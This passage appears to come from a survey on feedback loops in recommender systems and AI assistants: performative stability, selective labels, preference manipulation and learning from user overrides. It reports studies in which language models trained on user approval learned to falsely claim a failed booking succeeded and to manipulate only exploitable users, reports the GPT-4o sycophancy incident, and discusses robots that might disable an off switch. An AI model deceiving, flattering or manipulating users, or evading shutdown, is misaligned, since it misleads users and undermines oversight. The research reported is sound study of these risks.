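Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how people respond. Their result about random mixtures of models, which covered people without memory, has a counterpart for cases where the data depends on the entire history of deployed models. Both results rely on no-regret algorithms, which are learning methods whose long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Regret is the gap between these two errors.

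This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data that will test it. People whose tastes depend on everything they have been shown can't be harder to predict than such an opponent, so the guarantee covers them too. Farina and Perdomo show that the randomness of individual data points averages out, and conclude that a no-regret algorithm produces a performatively stable sequence. If D<sub>t</sub> is the data distribution in round t, this means that over T rounds

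average of E<sub>z∼D<sub>t</sub></sub> ℓ(z; θ<sub>t</sub>) ≤ min<sub>θ</sub> average of E<sub>z∼D<sub>t</sub></sub> ℓ(z; θ) + a term that shrinks to zero

In words, no single fixed model would have predicted noticeably better on the data that arose.

The result is very general, but it guarantees much less than the word "stable" suggests. Both the models and the people may keep changing. More importantly, as with a single stable model, the comparison uses only data that the deployed models produced.

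A stable sequence of predictions can hide the system's influence on a viewer, as the sports fan in Dean and Morgenstern's model shows. Suppose the system had predicted a perfect rating every time while it turned this viewer into a cooking fan. The viewer's ratings approach perfect ones, so the system's average error shrinks to zero and its sequence of predictions is stable. Yet the viewer would have remained a sports fan if the system had shown sport.

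Brown and colleagues had already warned that regret has no clear interpretation when people adapt to the model. Farina and Perdomo leave open which natural conditions would also make stable solutions optimal. The theorem is good evidence that ordinary learning methods can keep up with the people they influence, but it can't show that the influence is harmless.

Reaching stability may also require many deployments, each of which changes what people see. In the case without memory, the number of models needed grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is now the allowed gap from exact stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, look for stable mixtures that need far fewer models.

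### Outcomes the system never sees

All these results assume that the system observes the outcomes it needs to learn from. But a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such data selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for the cases the system selected. Recommender systems similarly get no feedback on videos they don't show. If a feed stops recommending a topic the user has rejected, the system has no data on whether the user would have come back to it.

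*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can fail badly even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. In the paper's example, 90% of people have the feature x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and everyone has a positive outcome. If the example is treated as a lending problem, every applicant would repay. The bank predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for click probabilities, and accepts applicants for whom θx is at least 0. The parameter θ can take any value from 0 to a maximum, set here to 3.

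This model is crude, because raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, which predicts 50% for both groups and accepts everyone. But if it starts with any positive θ, it accepts only the 10%, sees that they all repay, and raises θ to the maximum. The new model predicts that just 5% of the others would repay, so the bank keeps rejecting them and never finds out that the prediction is wrong.

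Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining against a worst case. For each rejected applicant, the bank needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. If it knows nothing, these are 0 and 1. Write Δ for the loss if the applicant would have repaid minus the loss if not. The expected loss is then the loss for non-repayment plus Δ times the probability of repayment, so it is highest at one of the two limits. To keep the function smooth, they replace this maximum with a slightly larger quantity:

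ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(e<sup>lΔ</sup> + e<sup>uΔ</sup>)

where 0 stands for non-repayment. The bank uses this formula for rejected applicants and the ordinary loss for accepted ones. Applied to the example, starting from a positive θ, the method gives:

| How the bank retrains | θ | Predicted repayment, the 10% | Predicted repayment, the 90% | Whom the bank accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With everyone's outcomes | 0 | 50% | 50% | Everyone |
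| With accepted applicants only | 3 | 95% | 5% | The 10% |
| Worst case, limits of 0 and 1 | 0.105 | 53% | 47% | The 10% |
| Worst case, limits of 0.2 and 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Everyone |

The worst-case method brings θ close to the value the bank would choose if it could see everything, even when the bank knows nothing about the rejected applicants. But the method still rejects the 90%, because 47% falls just short of the cutoff. A model can therefore be close to the stable one and still make very different decisions. Here, the bank can fix this if it knows that at least a fifth of the rejected applicants would repay.

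Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the worst-case method can stray when the model does influence people. Let η be the convergence factor εβ/γ from the original theorem, which must be below 1, and let κ be the largest difference that one round of worst-case retraining can make compared with retraining on all outcomes. In the long run, the distance from the stable model is at most

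κ / (1 − η)

For example, if κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the distance is eventually at most 0.2. The bound on κ shrinks when the bank rejects fewer people or has narrower limits on their chances of repaying. The theorem doesn't prove that the method converges, so the model might keep moving within this distance. It also assumes that the data changes gradually with the model, which the authors concede may not be true if people react to a yes-or-no decision.

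The bank can narrow the limits by comparing rejected applicants with similar ones it has accepted. Suppose the probability of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants. If 60% of a certain type of accepted applicant repay, then between 45% and 75% of rejected applicants one unit away would repay.

The researchers tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. They based the applicants' credit scores and repayment rates on real data, but made up the rule for how the bank's predictions changed the scores. The simulation also penalised differences between the average predicted scores of Black and white applicants. The gap between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants quickly fell to about 0.1. The worst-case method ended up closer to the stable model than any alternative tested,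 and its performative risk was about the same as that of a bank that could see every outcome.

However, closeness to the stable model had little effect on prediction error. When the researchers gave the method a maximum change that was up to 50% too high or too low, the final distance from the stable model ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, but the performative risk was 0.336 every time. The distance was smallest when the figure was half the true value, which is too low for the theoretical guarantee to hold. In two versions of the simulation with stronger influence, a method that fills in missing outcomes with its own predictions matched the error of the bank that saw every outcome, even though it ended farther from the stable model.

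The method also requires knowing how quickly repayment changes among people the bank always rejects. The bank can't learn this from the applicants it normally accepts, so it needs expert knowledge or has to accept some applicants at random. With 2,000 random acceptances, the researchers estimated the maximum change at 0.287, nearly twice the true 0.15, but using that estimate raised the performative risk by only 0.001.

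## When a system benefits from changing what people want

Recommendations can change people's interests even if the system gains nothing from the change, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff quotes this passage and asks whether anyone has evidence that this is already happening.

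Russell's argument needs four premises:

1. Content changes what people want.
2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.
3. Training rewards the system for later clicks as well as the next one.
4. Training can find the recommendations that produce the change.

### Objections to each premise

The experiments on X and YouTube gave mixed evidence on whether content changes what people want. zdgroff also notes that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes them more likely to click on its later videos, even if their tastes haven't changed. The system gets those clicks either way, so it still benefits from the influence.

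*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences may be easier to satisfy. The platform may have more content that suits them, and people with a strong taste for one thing may engage more than people with mild tastes. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who ignores every video is perfectly predictable but brings in no clicks. It was enough in the coin example only because the goal there was to minimise prediction error. Russell's argument therefore depends on people with extreme views clicking more, and the passage gives no data on whether they do.

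Many recommenders optimise only the next response, so the premise about later clicks is false for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that almost every social media platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them. Platforms have no good way to measure how one ranking decision affects their long-term goals. Training therefore doesn't reward such a system for making a user easier to please next month.

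Some platforms do now reward later behaviour. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe such a system at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images. If a user opens an image and goes on to save or download others, the system credits the opened image with

r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ²r<sub>3</sub> + …

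where r<sub>i</sub> is the value of the i-th action that follows in the session and γ, which is at most 1, sets how quickly the credit fades. Wang and colleagues looked for early signs that someone who had been using the app at most one day a week would soon use it at least three days a week. Saves and long chains of related images were among the best signs. In live tests, the new rewards increased both engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed them in its main feed, search and notifications.

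Other platforms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward added up over many steps. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users. People watched 8.85% more videos with a system that maximised engagement over a whole session than with one that maximised the next response. Neither this result nor Pinterest's shows that tastes changed, since both systems may just have found better starting points for browsing. But Pinterest's reward increases whether an image suits the user's existing tastes or creates a new one.

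zdgroff doubts that current systems can learn the strategy through training, because the gain from changing people is probably small compared with the noise in the data and with the gain from showing people what they already click on. In a small simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*) found that a standard reinforcement learning method consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new opinions then succeeded more often. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the simulated users to change in this way.

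A commenter on zdgroff's post, reallyeli, suggests a simpler explanation than Russell's for extreme content in feeds: people click on it straight away. To compare the two, suppose a calm video always has a 50% chance of a click, while an extreme video has a 40% chance for the first ten showings and 60% after that, because the user has become more extreme. A system that maximises the next click always shows calm videos. Showing only extreme videos would get 10 clicks on average over 20 showings, the same as showing only calm ones, but 58 over 100 showings, compared with 50. Only a system that counts enough later clicks would therefore show extreme videos. But if they had a 60% chance from the start, both kinds of system would show them, and seeing them in the feed would not be evidence for Russell's explanation.

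Researchers' observations of real platforms look more like the second case. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest and fills people's feeds accordingly. A system that only predicts the next response would make the same error. To support Russell's explanation, researchers would have to find a system that gives up clicks now and gains more later because its users have changed.

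### How short-sighted training can still reward influence

Optimising only the next response doesn't always remove the incentive to influence people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a system's score, and hidden when the system trains as if the incentive weren't there. They show that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same.

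Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but 1 less at the next step. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the top 20% regularly replace the bottom 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate earned more at later steps, so they scored higher overall and were copied.

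A second test is closer to what a recommender does. The learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, and predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the noise from the other in the next round. With ordinary training, learners correctly predicted about zero. With selection, they often wrongly predicted more than 0.5 because it made their next task easier.

Selection isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so most of its data came from cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation therefore included rewards that its earlier cooperation had made possible. A recommender that learns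 from people it has already influenced could make the same error.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. When the researchers selected among 20 copies of the network by accuracy, predictions improved sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the larger change in interests, because above 60% accuracy, networks trained with selection had changed users more than equally accurate networks trained without it. The researchers built this influence on users into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training procedures, not about real readers.

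Platforms do something similar by hand. Suppose a company tries five models on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. Even if every model learns only from the next click, one that happens to make its users easier to please will have an advantage by the end of the month. A training objective that rewards only the next click therefore doesn't rule out the incentive, though nobody has measured how much this matters in practice.

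The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefits from any influence it has. A platform would do this by regularly reassigning users to different models during a test. Swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma test, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

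### Estimating the change before deployment

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users. The platform trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and a fixed formula turns those preferences into the probability of each choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

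The platform can then run the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers some items, the model draws a choice, and the platform adds that choice to the history and re-estimates the preferences. Repeating this many times forecasts how preferences would change.

The method depends on knowing the formula that links preferences to choices. In the A-or-B example, the system couldn't separate preference from blind acceptance because it lacked this formula. In the researchers' simulation, a somewhat inaccurate formula made the estimates only slightly worse, but one that treated blind acceptance as preference would presumably make them much worse.

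A forecast doesn't say whether the change is bad, so the method compares it with a reference, meaning a way of developing that the designers consider safe. If u is the user's preferences under the new system, u<sub>ref</sub> is the reference preferences, and x is the item the user chose, each choice adds

x · u − x · u<sub>ref</sub>

to the measured distance. For example, a video that is worth 0.9 to the user now but would have been worth 0.2 under the reference adds 0.7.

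Carroll and colleagues measure shifts in a user's preferences against two baselines, the preferences the user started with and those the user would have after the same time with random recommendations. To penalise shifts, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which rate the user's choices by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones, and by those the user would have under random recommendations.

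They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users started near 130° but chose more consistently near 80° and 270°, so a system could increase engagement by moving them. These are the average totals:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
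| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next response only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by leading users to choose things that had no value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this, but it also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

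The penalised systems were rewarded for doing well by the reference preferences, so their better scores on those preferences are unsurprising. A more useful finding is that the method still worked when the researchers trained the long-term system entirely on the learned model of users. With the penalty, that system scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures. The learned model underestimated the harm from the unpenalised system, putting its value by initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but still ranked the penalised system higher. These results assume that users behave like the simulated ones, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a system benefits from manipulating users.

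Choosing the reference is harder. If it is a user's initial preferences, any change looks suspicious, even learning to like jazz by hearing some. Random recommendations allow for change, but they don't represent what people would watch without a recommender. They also aren't neutral, because in the simulation they moved users in the opposite direction from the unpenalised systems. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to compare against how people would develop if they could see all the content and choose freely, but no such data can exist. They therefore treat a large distance from the reference as a reason to investigate a system, not as proof of harm.

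### Which preferences should count

Even perfect forecasts would leave open whose judgment the system should follow if a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this question with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the possible situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function

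R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking them and rates each showing at −100. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original state. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row:

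| Whose preferences count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

A recommender trained on long-term engagement maximises something like the last row, because it records each response as it happens. Influencing the person gives the same total reward as not influencing them after two showings, and more from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once but not back. If the average reward after the change is higher than it could ever be without it, a system that optimises over a long enough period will make the change, because a one-time loss of reward matters less as the period grows.

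Most people would side with Bob's original preferences. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates running at first and comes to love it, and many people would then side with the later self. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone which self is right.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, or rules for what the system should maximise. Three use the preferences people have as a result of what the system does. Real-time reward uses Bob's preferences at each step, and final reward uses those he ends up with. Final reward is more permissive, since it would justify turning him into a conspiracy theorist for the sake of a single showing. Myopic reward counts only the next step, so it protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. It fails on clickbait, which people click on now but trust the system less for later. Carroll and colleagues note that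 YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful influence but prevents the system from accounting for other kinds.

Another group of rules uses preferences that the system can't alter. Initial reward uses the person's starting preferences, natural-shift reward uses those the person would have developed without the system, and privileged reward uses those the designers consider correct. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, initial reward keeps him one, and if he loses interest on his own, the system pulls him back. Natural-shift reward allows change but gives no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Privileged reward requires someone to decide which preferences are correct.

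These rules can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

The last two rules restrict influence instead. Constrained real-time reward requires preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system, which would rule out a language app that made people enjoy French. ParetoUD allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could develop. From those options, it picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. Bob's two sets of preferences conflict, so under this rule the system can never show him anything.

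These failures occur even though the examples assume that the system knows every preference and how it will change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to settle for acceptable trade-offs, as people do when they help friends whose wishes change. A platform that optimises long-term engagement without considering these trade-offs is still choosing one, because this objective favours the preferences that its own recommendations produce.

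### AI assistants trained on approval

Companies commonly train AI assistants on human judgments of their answers. People usually judge an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare this method to final reward. An answer can get a high rating by being good or by persuading the reader that it is good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because they couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use among users who approved of this. When only 2% of users would reward such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from hints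 about their personality and behaved normally with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

One of their settings closely resembles Russell's argument. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, and so gained reward by changing what users did before they gave the later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and they designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce such strategies when they are rewarded, but not that real users would reward them. Adding safety training to fix the problem hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another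 language model to filter the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A milder problem reached real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

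The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI trained the model partly on approval and then selected it by approval, as in the selection procedure that Krueger and colleagues tested. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The incident also fits the simpler explanation that people approve of flattery straight away, without the model changing them first.

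OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the incident, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people come to resent, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But it would also reward an assistant for making people easier to satisfy, unless the company measures that change separately.

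*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, reports two problems with approval ratings. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict these ratings favours flattery. People also tend not to rate clarifying questions, so the model favours long answers over asking what the user meant. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and now use them only to help rank candidate answers.

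It is less clear whether training on human feedback generally causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. If an objection has the same slight effect on two models, one that was 55% sure may switch its answer while one that was 95% sure may not. The paper finds that training after the initial stage has much more effect on how firmly a model holds its answers than on how far a user's claim moves it. A change in the number of switched answers may therefore reflect a change in confidence rather than a greater tendency to please.

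None of these studies measures whether agreeable assistants change what real people think. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) addresses this with an experiment in which people discuss contested opinions with an assistant or get feedback on their own writing. The experiment compares a model's ordinary behaviour with more sycophantic versions and records changes in people's opinions, confidence and writing as well as their approval, so it can distinguish liking an agreeable answer from being changed by it. To test Russell's argument, researchers would also need to bring the same people back later and check whether those whose opinions had changed were now easier to please.

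## What an override reveals

Overrides seem safer to learn from than approval, because users make them despite the system's influence. But people also reject good recommendations out of habit, by mistake or because they have no time to read them, so the system needs a way to estimate how much weight to give each override.

An override is informative about a fact if its probability, given what the system showed, depends on that fact. Let the fact be whether a recommendation was bad for the user. Write h for the probability that the user overrides a bad recommendation and f for the probability that the user overrides a good one. The override is informative if h and f differ, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

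odds of a bad recommendation after an override = odds before × h / f

If the user follows the recommendation instead, the multiplier is (1 − h) / (1 − f).

Take 100 recommendations, half of them bad, and users who override 60% of bad ones and 10% of good ones. They override 30 bad recommendations and 5 good ones, so an override raises the chance that the recommendation was bad from 50% to 30/35, or 86%. They follow 20 bad and 45 good ones, so following lowers the chance to 20/65, or 31%. Other rates give very different results:

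| Share of bad ones overridden | Share of good ones overridden | Chance it was bad, after an override | Chance it was bad, after following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 6% | 1% | 86% | 49% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

If users override every kind of recommendation at the same 5% rate, the system learns nothing from whether they override or follow one. If they override rarely but selectively, it learns a lot from each override and almost nothing from each recommendation they follow. When they override most recommendations, it learns more from the ones they follow.

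A high override rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They argue that overrides are signal, not noise, but these rates don't show whether clinicians overrode bad alerts more often than good ones. A heavy workload can make the override rates for good and bad recommendations more similar. According to IESE Insight, a business school publication, managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. If the users in the first row were overloaded half the time, and overrode a random 50% of recommendations while overloaded, the chance that an overridden recommendation was bad would be only 65%.

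The condition "given what the system showed" separates the system's influence from the user's judgment. For example, a feed might put the videos it predicts a user will like in the top row and the rest in the bottom row. If the user skips 20% of the top row and 90% of the bottom row, whatever the videos are, the predictions will look accurate in the log even if they are worthless. Within each row, however, h equals f, so the skips give no information about the user's preferences.

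The platform also has to know h and f, but the log contains only the overall override rate. The rate in the first example would still be 35% if users overrode 35% of good recommendations and 35% of bad ones. To tell these cases apart, the platform needs some recommendations whose quality it can learn another way, such as from a later outcome.

### When to give way to the user

A system can learn from an override without obeying it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine should let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot.

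If the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A faultless person would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

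If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

which falls to 0.2, the value of acting at once, when e is 40%. That is also the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts. With equal stakes, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only for someone who errs less often than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

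Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the person to make different numbers of mistakes on good and bad actions. In the notation used above, and with stakes of 1, waiting is worth

P(good) × (1 − f) − P(bad) × (1 − h)

For someone who stops 60% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, the value of waiting is 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.38, so the robot should wait. For someone who stops 5% of both, it is 0.19, slightly less than the value of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off for reasons unrelated to U to being struck by lightning. The possibility of such a shutdown gives the robot no reason to wait.

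An override can give a robot information about an action without being strong enough evidence to justify stopping. If the action has a 40% chance of being bad, and the person stops 12% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, an override raises that chance to 44%. The robot should update its estimate, but if a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, acting is still better on average. With those stakes, deferring is better only if the override makes the action more likely bad than good.

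The calculation relies on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which a feedback loop can inflate. In the A-or-B example, 90% of users choose A, so the system could estimate that A suits 90% of them. It would then defer only to users who err less than 10% of the time. But half of the users prefer B, so the correct threshold is 50%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is of little use.

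The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the person knows the action's exact value. The second assumption fits a viewer who has seen a film before better than one who hasn't. The off switch is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with another source, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

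A model that defers to a mistaken person can become less accurate. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) asked 21 versions of eight language models to list possible diagnoses for 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. With that reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the clinician had listed it, and 5.4 points less often when the clinician had not. GPT-4o's drop in the latter case was 29.8 points.

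Taken at face value, these averages favour using the clinician's input if the clinician's list is right more than about a fifth of the time. But some of the gain probably came from models repeating the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list, which wouldn't help that clinician. The loss matters more, because clinicians who have missed the diagnosis most need an independent answer.

### Managers who overrode an algorithm

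A car parts retailer tested whether it should follow its buyers' overrides of an algorithm. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports the results, and George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the set-up. The algorithm flagged poorly selling products for removal from stores, and the buyers overrode more than half of its choices. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

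Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the overrides helped there because suppliers told buyers how new parts were selling elsewhere, while the algorithm had no sales history for them. Interviews with the buyers support this explanation, though the experiment didn't test it. The overrides lowered profit overall because most of the products were established ones, for which the algorithm had plenty of data.

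Overrides may work better when people correct the algorithm's inputs and leave the final calculation to it. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let 24 buyers at a spare parts chain change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention, even though only 521 of the 17,476 products were new. The two experiments show that a company can't judge its managers' knowledge from one kind of override, but they don't prove that correcting the forecast is the better method, because they tested different tools.

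Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, found both good and bad overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm there sets a price for each product in each country. Managers can lower it, but they must apply the same discount in every country. The researchers used the company's forecasts to compare the profit margin at the algorithm's price with the margin at the manager's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference.

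In the first experiment, they blocked overrides from the worse half of this ranking for 15 days. Prices rose by 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%, probably from a low starting level. In the second, they blocked all overrides for 13 days. Among the products that managers had tried to change, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no significant change. But blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit.

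Zalando could therefore screen overrides by their predicted effect. However, the screen uses the company's own forecasts, so it would also block a manager who had noticed that a forecast was badly wrong. The researchers measured actual profit, so the experiments show that the screen works on average. But they covered only two weeks, which is too short to show the benefit of discounting winter coats to avoid having unsold stock in spring.

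The direction and size of a correction can also help predict its quality. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 demand forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. A company that recorded only whether a manager changed the forecast would miss this pattern.

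### What a replacement adds

When a user rejects one film out of 100, the system is left with 99 other possibilities. If the user also picks a replacement, that choice identifies a film that is better than the rejected one. The replacement can be something the system would never have shown, so it partly makes up for limited exposure.

Editing a recommendation adds still more information. If a doctor changes a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, the system learns that the drug was probably right, that the dose was too high, and roughly by how much. For this reason, Singh and colleagues consider such modifications the most informative kind of override.

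*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a method for learning from replacements that are better than the original but may not be the best possible. Its simplest algorithm scores a list by adding up weights for the list's features. If a user replaces a thriller with a documentary, the algorithm raises the weight for documentaries and lowers the weight for thrillers. The films the user kept are in both lists, so they don't affect the weights.

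The theory measures how good the user's corrections are. If R is the value to the user, a correction is α-informative when

R(correction) − R(original) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(original)]

for some α between 0 and 1. If the original is worth 4, the best possible answer is worth 10 and α is 0.25, the correction must be worth at least 5.5. For a linear scoring rule like the one above, the average gap between the best answers and the system's answers over T rounds is at most

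C / (α√T) + (average shortfall) / α

where C is a constant and the shortfall is the amount by which a correction misses the required value. Four times as many corrections halve the first term. If users make only half as much progress with each correction, the system needs four times as many for the same guarantee. The second term doesn't shrink with more data, so the guarantee offers no protection against mistakes that users keep making.

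Users of AI writing and coding assistants override the model whenever they edit a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from these edits. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text or to prefer it to the draft. The choice matters because the model wrote much of the edited text. If a draft contains five errors and the user fixes one, imitation teaches the model to repeat the other four. Training on the preference emphasizes what the user changed.

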